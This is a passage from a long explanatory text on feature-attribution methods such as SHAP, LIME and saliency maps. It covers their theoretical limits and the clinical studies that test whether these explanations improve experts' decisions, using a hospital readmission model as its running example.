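### What the impossibility theorems prove

The examples so far use a model built to cause problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP with independent filling has both properties. Matched filling isn't linear, because it can give a nonzero score to a feature whose curve is flat.

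The theorem concerns questions such as whether a slightly higher creatinine level would raise or lower a patient's prediction. If a model's only feature is the exact creatinine level, completeness requires that feature's importance score to equal the patient's prediction minus the average, say 28 − 17.5 = 10.5. The score would be 10.5 whether the model's curve was rising, falling or flat at her creatinine level.

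With more features, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near a patient and any importance score, some model has both. They leave the model unchanged near the patient and bend it elsewhere until the score comes out as required. Anyone who relies on the score alone therefore faces this limit:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a nurse uses a rule to decide from creatinine's importance score whether a higher creatinine level would raise a model's prediction. The rule's sensitivity is the share of models with this behaviour that it is guaranteed to recognise, and its specificity is the share of other models that it is guaranteed to reject. If its sensitivity is 80%, it may still be wrong about 80% of the models without this behaviour, so it guarantees no more than answering at random would.

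The theorem applies only to features that take many values, so it doesn't cover the yes-or-no readmission model. It also requires that the data used for the average include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the family of models be flexible enough to include the bent versions, as neural networks are. Even then, it is a worst-case result. It proves that models that defeat the nurse's rule exist, but training might seldom produce them.

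Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained in the usual way. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded to small changes in the feature. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images.

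Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival comparison. That inference isn't safe in general, because a feature can have a score of zero and still change the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on different grounds. They start from sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) they found small models in which irrelevant features had higher scores than relevant ones. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) they prove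 that such models exist for every number of features above two or three.

One of their examples has four yes-or-no features. The model outputs yes if features 1 and 2 are present, if 2, 3 and 4 are present, or if 1 and 3 are present and 4 is absent. When only features 3 and 4 are present, it outputs no. The absence of 1 and 2 guarantees that output, and so does the absence of 2 together with the presence of 4. Feature 3 is not part of either combination, yet its Shapley value is 0.083, while feature 4, which helps to guarantee the output, has a value of 0.

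The proofs cover yes-or-no functions in which every combination of features is equally common. They also depend on the definition of relevance. Feature 3 does affect the model's answer in other cases, and learning that it is present raises the expected answer, which is the effect a Shapley value measures. So the calculation is correct, but someone who reads the ranking as a list of the features that determined the decision will sometimes look at the wrong feature.

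Their first paper also compared the scores from SHAP software with exact Shapley values, which are feasible to compute for certain kinds of model. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order. The scores on a hospital's chart can therefore be inaccurate estimates of Shapley values, which are hard to interpret even when they are exact.

### Correlated features and retrained models

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking follows the importance scores of the model it describes, a stable one stays the same whichever model retraining produces, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

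The two readmission models are enough to follow the proof. Creatinine scores higher than urea in model f and lower in model g. A complete ranking must put one above the other. Suppose it puts creatinine first. If the ranking is stable, it must keep that order when the hospital retrains and gets g, which makes it unfaithful to g. A stable ranking that put urea first would be unfaithful to f.

So the theorem is sound, but how much it matters depends on whether anyone needs all three properties. A hospital that has bought one model wants to know what that model does, and has no reason to expect the same ranking from another model. The theorem is a more serious problem for researchers who train one model and report its ranking as a discovery about a disease.

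To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random choices made in training. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had its less common order of importance in more than a tenth of the models. Their introduction describes this as a change in the most important feature, but the survey didn't measure that. One unstable pair anywhere in the ranking was enough for a dataset to count, so datasets with more features had more chances. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

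In data on breast tumours, for example, two measurements of cell size, largest perimeter and largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. Among 50 models, their order of importance reversed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, and other scientists have not yet reviewed it. A computer has checked the proofs but not the survey. The paper gives two conflicting figures, 60% and 32%, for the survey's chance of detecting instability at its chosen threshold. The researchers also offer their own remedy, DASH, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is widespread. These concerns don't affect the short proof, but someone else needs to confirm the 68%.

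### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

Nearly all of them accepted that the numbers would differ, since a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things. They were troubled when the methods gave different top features, ranked features differently, or disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the output. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted against the applicant in one explanation and in her favour in another. By these standards, the four sets of readmission scores conflict badly. High creatinine is the top feature in one set and gets nothing in another, and urea's score changes sign.

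The researchers then showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists online and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or said they didn't know. The data scientists use such tools professionally, so a clinician who receives only one chart is very unlikely to know that another method would have contradicted it.

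*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with a setting that controls how much agreement to require. This might produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because two methods that share an assumption can both be wrong.

Clinicians may be less concerned than data scientists. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed each clinician alerts for two patients, with the three main factors behind each alert according to two methods. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alert first, and the other left it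 out. For the second, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

The clinicians did not consider the conflicts a major concern as long as the alerts were accurate. Most would treat an alert as a reason to examine the patient, and for that purpose it may not matter which factor comes first. But Rahman and colleagues had chosen cases in which the prediction was correct. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether a prediction is correct, and a clinician might use the explanation to find out. One doctor preferred the method that "fits with my ground truth", which is a judgment of plausibility.

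### Testing heatmaps by breaking the model

For image models, importance scores usually appear as a heatmap, like the saliency maps in the COVID-19 study. Heatmaps are hard to check by eye, because a map that outlines the object in a picture looks convincing even if it has nothing to do with the model's decision, and a program that only traces edges would produce a similar map.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposes a test that doesn't depend on how the map looks. Everything a network has learned is in its adjustable numbers, so the tester replaces these with random ones and draws the map again. The tester can replace all of them at once, work through the network layer by layer, or change only one layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. A second test compares the maps of two trained networks, one of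 which learned from images with shuffled labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, identifies two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, whose maps did not depend on the network's learned parameters or its training data. Both methods had done well on other measures of quality, which had therefore missed this basic fault.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps of the trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore made images with two objects and trained networks to label only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation and a simpler method both passed the test, and the maps highlighted the object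 that determined the label. The original test therefore isn't a good enough reason to reject guided backpropagation for every use.

Developers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image model and takes the large change in the maps as evidence that they show which parts of a picture the model uses. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a map that changes with the model's numbers passes even if it highlights the wrong part of the picture.

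### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

A more demanding test is to plant a known fault in a model and see whether explanations reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a model could recognise the class by that mark. They counted a model as faulty if adding the mark to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time. In normal models, this happened less than 10% of the time.

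The heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes if the tester knew what to look for and examined images that contained it. They were less effective for the blur, which has no clear outline. A tester who saw only images without the mark could not reliably use the methods to tell a faulty model from a normal one. This is a serious limitation, because someone who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to pick out the images that have one.

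The heatmaps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave a normal model an image with a tag, the heatmap could highlight the tag even though the model didn't rely on it. A radiologist who saw that heatmap might reject a sound model.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. No type of explanation helped people detect the fault if they had not been warned. Only one type helped those who had, and only when the shortcut was a visible mark. That type measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes, so the user must already suspect a particular concept.

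*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations separate faulty models from normal ones when the shortcut is unknown, and argues, more optimistically, that some methods may be effective. A person looking at a few maps may miss a difference that a statistical measure can detect, so the two results can both be right.

The COVID-19 researchers had better conditions than the people in this experiment, because they were already suspicious and their X-rays had the markers on them. Swapping the markers also ruled out the kind of false alarm that Adebayo and colleagues found.

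### How defenders of the scores reply

Many defenders accept these results and blame the way people use the scores. They recommend settling the question before choosing a method. An auditor who asks whether a lender's formula contains a forbidden feature needs independent filling, or the formula itself. A researcher who asks what a blood test reveals about risk has a reason to prefer matched filling. A nurse who asks what would happen if the patient's kidneys recovered needs neither kind of filling, because she can get the answer by rerunning the model. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that the question should come first, and say that a precisely defined task often has a simple, direct solution.

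Another reply is to average over retrained models. DASH trains many models, typically 25 or more, and averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. If half the hospital's retrained models were f and half were g, the averages for this patient would be 6.25 for the admission and 2.125 for each kidney test. These averages fairly summarize what models trained on these records tend to use, and they give the two tests equal scores because the records don't favor either. But they are false of the model on the ward, which ignores urea and is the one the nurse needs to know about.

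Madsen and colleagues, who now include Adebayo, propose changing how models are trained. An ordinary model is not trained on inputs with missing features, so any method that removes features gives it unfamiliar input. Their language model, Steerling-8B, was trained on text with some words hidden, so it has learned to handle positions where the word is missing. They argue that this makes scores based on removing words more trustworthy. The evidence comes from the company's own work on text.

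Suppose the hospital in the readmission example applied the same idea and trained a model on records with some of the blood results hidden at random. If creatinine was missing, a good model would use urea instead and still give this patient 28 points. Her scores would then be 6.5, 2 and 2, as with matched filling, but they would now be faithful, because this model does use urea when creatinine is missing.

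A simpler repair is to treat correlated features as one. If the analyst combines creatinine and urea into "kidney tests", the calculation has only two players, and every step uses combinations that occur in the records. The admission then gets 6.25 and the kidney tests get 4.25 for f, g, h and the vendor's disguised model, with both kinds of filling. Experts are well placed to say which features belong together. But the chart no longer shows which blood test the model uses, so nobody reading it would be warned about the dehydrated patient whose urea is high and whose creatinine is normal. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also still applies, because they extend it to groups of features.

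The most reliable approach is to treat an importance score as a hypothesis and test it by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. Four extra runs are enough to tell the readmission models apart.

| Patient unlike any on record | f | g | h | Disguised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High creatinine, normal urea, no recent admission | 14 | 10 | 34 | 10 |
| High creatinine, normal urea, recent admission | 28 | 18 | 48 | 72 |
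| Normal creatinine, high urea, no recent admission | 10 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Normal creatinine, high urea, recent admission | 18 | 28 | 18 | 72 |

These patients are as imaginary as the ones that independent filling uses, but a specialist can look at each one separately and judge whether such a person could be a real patient, whereas a Shapley value combines them into an average. It also helps to make realistic changes. If the tester sets both kidney results to normal together, the patient's score falls from 28 to 18 in all four models, including the one whose use of kidney tests is hidden.

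Larger models need many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would show whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. The test would never raise a false alarm and would catch a real response more than 90% of the time, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. A computer can do this many runs before a hospital starts to use the model, but there isn't time for a nurse to do them during a discharge. The number of runs grows very quickly with the number of features changed at once, so testers have to choose which combinations to check. A kidney specialist who knows that dehydration raises urea more than creatinine can tell them where to start.

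## Whether explanations improve experts' decisions

Even if a computer made all those runs and confirmed that the nurse's chart describes the model correctly, the hospital still wouldn't know whether she makes better decisions with the chart than without it. The hospital would need an experiment to find out, and the result would depend heavily on what the researchers compare, because an explanation can make experts more accurate without helping them notice more of the model's mistakes.

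### The comparisons a trial needs

A complete trial measures the performance of experts alone, the model alone, experts with the model's prediction, and experts with both the prediction and its explanation. The difference between the last two results is the explanation's contribution. Researchers who compare experts given explained predictions only with unaided experts attribute the prediction's effect to the explanation as well. Measuring the model alone lets researchers check whether the experts add anything to it. They should also separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong, to tell whether the experts relied on it appropriately.

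Suppose nurses and a model both predict, yes or no, whether each of 100 patients will return within a month. The model is right in 80 cases. The nurses alone are right in 65, and are equally accurate whether or not the model is right. Once they see its predictions, they agree with it 80% of the time, again whether or not it is right. They are then right in 64 of the 80 cases where the model is right and in 4 of the 20 where it is wrong, for a total of 68.

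Now suppose an explanation makes every prediction more convincing, and the nurses' agreement with the model rises to 90%, whether the model is right or wrong. They are then right in 72 of the 80 cases the model gets right and 2 of the 20 it gets wrong, so their total rises from 68 to 74, even though they catch two of the model's mistakes instead of four. The hospital could have got the same improvement by telling them to follow the model more often.

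A more useful explanation would help the nurses tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. They might then agree with the model 85% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong.

| Correct answers | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Nurses with the prediction | 64 | 4 | 68 |
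| With an explanation that raises all agreement to 90% | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| With an explanation that helps them spot errors | 68 | 10 | 78 |

In the last row, the nurses agree with the model in 78 cases, slightly fewer than the 80 without any explanation, but get ten more answers right. Researchers who measured only agreement would conclude that this explanation had failed, while those who measured only total accuracy would find that both explanations had worked but not that they work in quite different ways.

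The difference matters if the model gets worse. When experts agree with a model in a share a of cases, whether or not it is right, and the model is right in a share p of cases,

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

Raising agreement by 10 percentage points therefore changes accuracy by 10 × (2p − 1) points. Accuracy rises by 6 points with the model in the example, but falls by 2 points, from 44% to 42%, with a model that is right in only 40 of 100 cases.

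If a trial includes only correct advice, any explanation that makes people agree with the advice more often will look beneficial. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study that was kept short by including only cases with correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could impair participants' performance.

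### Heatmaps from a biased model

A much larger trial included a model that the researchers had deliberately made unreliable. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

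The clinicians judged the first two cases without a model, and their accuracy was 73.0%. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions, which came from a standard model in three cases and a systematically biased one in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see a heatmap of the X-ray as well.

| Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
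|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, which are less dense in old people, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant such explanations to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them. The clinicians' errors were mostly diagnoses of conditions that the patients did not have.

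In the trial, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have helped partially, but even the upper end of the interval is well short of a full recovery.

On these estimates, a hospital that showed the heatmaps would benefit overall if fewer than about a third of its cases involved a biased model (4.4 / 13.5). Without heatmaps, the limit would be about a fifth (2.9 / 14.2). The difference supports showing the heatmaps, but the intervals are wide enough for chance to account for it, and removing the biased model would help far more than explaining it.

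The clinicians answered an online survey, which differs from work on a ward, and they did not specialise in reading X-rays. Radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better, but there is some evidence against this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), mentions an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical information made them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The experimenters had designed the explanations by hand, so a poor explanation method can't be the whole reason.

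Experts may not look more closely at an explanation when they need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked during simulated cases. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they gave none of the four types of explanation noticeably more attention when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of an explanation's usefulness also did not predict how much attention they had given it.

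### Persuading clinicians with medical reasons

Clinicians must work out for themselves why an area highlighted on a heatmap or a feature in a SHAP chart matters. Developers could add the medical reasoning in words. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. The clinicians made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with both the chart and a clinical explanation. The researchers used six cases for each form and balanced the order.

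Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with a clinical explanation, and higher acceptance went along with higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability. This is good evidence that medical reasons persuade clinicians more than a bar chart does. But it doesn't show that they made better decisions, because acceptance measures movement towards the advice, which could be wrong. The ratings don't show this either, because all three could rise with an explanation that persuaded people whether the advice was right or wrong, like the one that raised the nurses' agreement to 90%.

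In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, health professionals judged a clinical tool's output with and without an explanation. Adding the explanation did not significantly change their satisfaction, their trust or their sense of understanding how the tool had reached its recommendation. The professionals who most wanted to know the contributing features were less likely to think that the output alone would help them make safe decisions. Experts can therefore want an explanation and still not be satisfied by the one they get.

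### Ten clinicians and an ultrasound model

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues made all four comparisons in one small study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the stage of pregnancy from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each participant judged 65 images alone, repeated the task with the model's prediction at least a day later, and repeated it again with explanations added after at least one more day.

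The model was a version of the network that Rudin recommends for images. It compared parts of each picture with parts of its training pictures, so its explanations came from its own calculation. To keep them short, the researchers showed about four comparisons for each image, which covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

| | Average error, in days |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 |
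| Model alone | 9.4 |
| Clinicians with the prediction | 15.7 |
| Clinicians with the prediction and explanation | 14.3 |

The prediction clearly helped. The further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant. Based on the ten clinicians' individual changes, a 95% interval for the average effect of the explanations runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study is too small to rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm. The clinicians always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the change.

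Individual results varied widely around the average. With the explanations, errors fell for six clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and that clinician's error fell by 7.1 days. Another clinician's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and the error rose by 4.4 days. The second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

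Because the model was so much more accurate than the clinicians, anyone who followed it more closely was likely to improve. To test whether clinicians followed it at the right times, Nicolson and colleagues compared each clinician's original estimate with the model's. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards a model estimate that was closer to the truth, or did not move towards one that wasn't. Reliance was appropriate on 65.8% of images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was not significant. The measure is rather coarse, since a clinician who moves one day towards the model's estimate counts the same as one who adopts it.

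Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had tended to improve, though with ten people this could easily be a coincidence. In the eye-tracking study, by contrast, physicians' ratings did not match their attention.

The task was unusual because sonographers are not trained to judge the stage of pregnancy by eye. They normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that clinicians might react more consistently to explanations that are closer to how they already reason. Such explanations would probably be easier to use, but they could also make a wrong prediction look more reasonable.

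### Insulin doses with deliberately wrong reasons

A hospital in Shanghai has gone further in fitting explanations to what doctors expect. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that recommends insulin doses for inpatients. The team explained the doses with a method related to the Shapley value that also scores pairs of features. Three specialists reviewed the results, and the engineers turned their objections into constraints on the explanations.

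One patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. The specialists considered that medically wrong, and after the engineers added a constraint, the explanation showed the combination raising the dose. But the constraint applied only to the explanation and left the network's calculation unchanged. If the network had responded in the wrong direction, the original explanation was right and the correction hid a dangerous fault. The specialists rated the new explanations much higher, but their ratings measure plausibility and can't show whether the explanations had become more or less faithful to the network.

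Eight clinicians recommended doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the network's dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of an expert panel.

| | Average difference from the panel's dose, in units | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With the network's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
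| With the dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians did significantly better with the full system than alone, and the less experienced half accounted for most of the improvement. Neither showing them the network's dose nor adding the explanation produced a significant improvement by itself, so the study doesn't establish that the explanation helped beyond the dose alone. Clinicians' confidence rose significantly when they saw the network's dose and was higher still with the explanation.

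He and colleagues also tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. For ten cases, they kept the network's dose but shuffled the explanation so that each contribution was matched to the wrong feature. An expert checked that none of the resulting statements was medically plausible, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were the most vulnerable.

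So the clinicians did read the explanations, and false ones affected them. How they responded is less clear, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. The score falls when a doctor mistakenly changes a good dose because of an absurd explanation, but also when the explanation makes a doctor less sure of a good dose, which is a sensible reaction. It would also be useful to test wrong doses with convincing explanations, since that combination is more dangerous on a ward.

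### What the reviews count as a gain

Reviews can compensate for the small size of individual studies if those studies measured the right thing. Ud Din and colleagues collected 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models for medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported gains, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found harm.

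Some of these gains came from the model's predictions rather than the explanations. The 23 studies include one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time, so good changes outnumbered bad ones, but not by enough to raise accuracy much.

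Ud Din and colleagues rate this as one of only eight studies with a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations of predictions became more detailed. Most of the other studies were small, and 33 of the 51 had ten or fewer clinicians. The largest had 118 participants, so the 51 do not include the trial with 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues.

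Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the model's mistakes. Two found they did, two found they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, the researchers deliberately included cases the model had misclassified, and clinicians still followed the model 86% of the time.

The two successful studies used unusual explanations. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think such formats work because clinicians have to compare alternatives, but can look at a heatmap passively. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the two studies included only 26 clinicians. The strongest study in favour of counterfactual images tested 118 non-experts and mainly measured understanding,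 trust and satisfaction. Comparing cases also takes time, and the clinicians interviewed in Toronto did not want to see similar past patients when they were in a hurry.

A much larger review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The researchers had AI agents search for experiments, extract the results and combine them. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 papers. Their conventional review, published in 2024, mostly covered older kinds of AI. Both reviews report performance differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means people working with AI performed better.

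| Comparison | 2024 review | October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the reviews of both generations of AI, which have almost no studies in common, people do better at the task with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The same is true of the nurses in the invented example, who get 78 cases right even with the more useful explanation, while the model alone gets 80.

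In the 2026 review, gains over unaided people were larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). However, the analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had stronger AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory and say that it doesn't establish a cause. It also measures improvement over people working alone, so it can't distinguish the two explanations in the nurses' example, which would both count as gains. They report no link between explanations and doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone, a comparison available for only 171 of the results.

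The review excluded simple predictive models, so an experiment that paired the small readmission score with a SHAP chart would not have qualified. The review's results are more relevant to explanations that a language model writes. The agents could also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

### Asking the expert and the model separately

If people are poor at telling good advice from bad, a hospital could use a procedure that doesn't require them to. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the expert and the model each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the model's answer.

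Suppose a second nurse decides every case in which the first nurse disagrees with the model, and is right 65% of the time. When the model is right, the first nurse agrees with it in 52 cases, and the second nurse gets about 18 of the other 28 right. When the model is wrong, the first nurse disagrees with it in 13 cases, and the second nurse gets about 8 of those right. The total is about 79 correct answers, compared with 74 with the persuasive explanation and 78 with the more useful one. The hospital needs a second nurse in 41 of the 100 cases.

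The calculation assumes that the nurses' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. But cases the model gets wrong are often hard for people too, and two nurses may make the same mistake. Berger and colleagues therefore used real judgments from ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy and spotting faked videos. They combined the answers of people who had worked without AI and compared the result with the answers of people who had received its advice. The combined answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

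This was mainly because people ignored good advice. When the AI was right and contradicted someone's first answer, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. A second person who had not seen the AI's answer independently agreed with it 71% of the time. But people usually resisted wrong advice, keeping their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Separate judgments therefore did about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when it was wrong. They did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. They might not with a model as unreliable as the biased ones Jabbour and colleagues tested.

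Even compared with people who had received some form of explanation, separate judgments were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those last three all came from a task in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time without help, so asking a second person was little better than guessing.

Only one of the 16 comparisons involved domain experts. In that comparison, dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice, and separate judgments were about 3 points better. The other 15 used online reviews of beer, books and hotels, and some of these were also weak tests of explained advice. In three, people saw highlighted words or similar examples without the AI's answer, and in another the heatmap was random.

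The comparison is also between one person with advice and a procedure that often uses two people, so part of the advantage may come from the second opinion. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra work this takes. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets, and they suggest saving the most experienced staff for these cases. That could suit a radiology department where two people already read each image, but a discharge nurse on a night shift may have nobody to ask. The people in these datasets also did not work this way, since the researchers combined their answers afterwards.

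### What remains unmeasured in real use

Only four of the 51 imaging studies involved real or nearly real patients. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps while interpreting chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another, at three medical centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. The two studies differ in both specialty and explanation design, so comparing them doesn't show which of these led to the different results.

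Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured patient outcomes or followed clinicians over time. Clinicians might get better at using explanations, particularly if they find out how their cases end. They might also stop reading explanations after a few weeks, or lose some of their ability to judge cases alone. Researchers can't determine which of these happens from experiments that last an afternoon.

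Experiments also contain far more bad advice than most wards would see. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the predictions came from biased models. A nurse might read sensible explanations for weeks before seeing one that should make her question the prediction, and by then she may no longer be checking for problems. All the trials with professionals described here come from medicine. Credit officers and network analysts may respond differently, especially if they have more time for each decision.

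A trial on the wards would have to be large. Suppose nurses catch 20% of the model's mistakes without explanations, and the hospital wants to test whether explanations raise this to 30%. It needs about 290 mistakes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model is wrong in one case out of five, that means about 1,450 decisions with explanations and as many without. The number needed would be higher in practice, because decisions by the same nurse tend to resemble each other. A study of ten clinicians who judge a few dozen cases each would be too small.

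Readmissions are also harder to judge because the nurse's decision can change the outcome. If she follows a correct warning and her home visits keep the patient well, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record. The pneumonia patients with asthma looked safe for the same reason. The hospital could avoid this problem by giving some wards scores with explanations and others scores alone, then comparing readmission rates. It would learn whether the explanations helped patients, but not whether they helped by letting nurses catch the model's mistakes.

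## Explanations written by language models

A hospital planning such a trial would also have to choose the form of its explanations. Staff who find charts slow to read may prefer a sentence or two. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, can write these in seconds. For the patient who scores 28, it might write that she is at high risk because of her recent admission and poor kidney results. The nurse can't tell from this sentence whether it accurately describes how the risk model reached its score, because software can produce the same words in very different ways.

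### Where the sentence comes from

One way to use a language model is to calculate importance scores first and have it put them into words, as in the written heartbeat reports that Khalid and colleagues showed to cardiologists. Anyone can compare the text with the scores, but the text repeats any fault in them, and the language model can add faults of its own. If it turns a Shapley value of 4.25 for creatinine into advice that treating the patient's kidneys would lower her risk by 4.25 points, it makes both of the causal mistakes that people make with charts.

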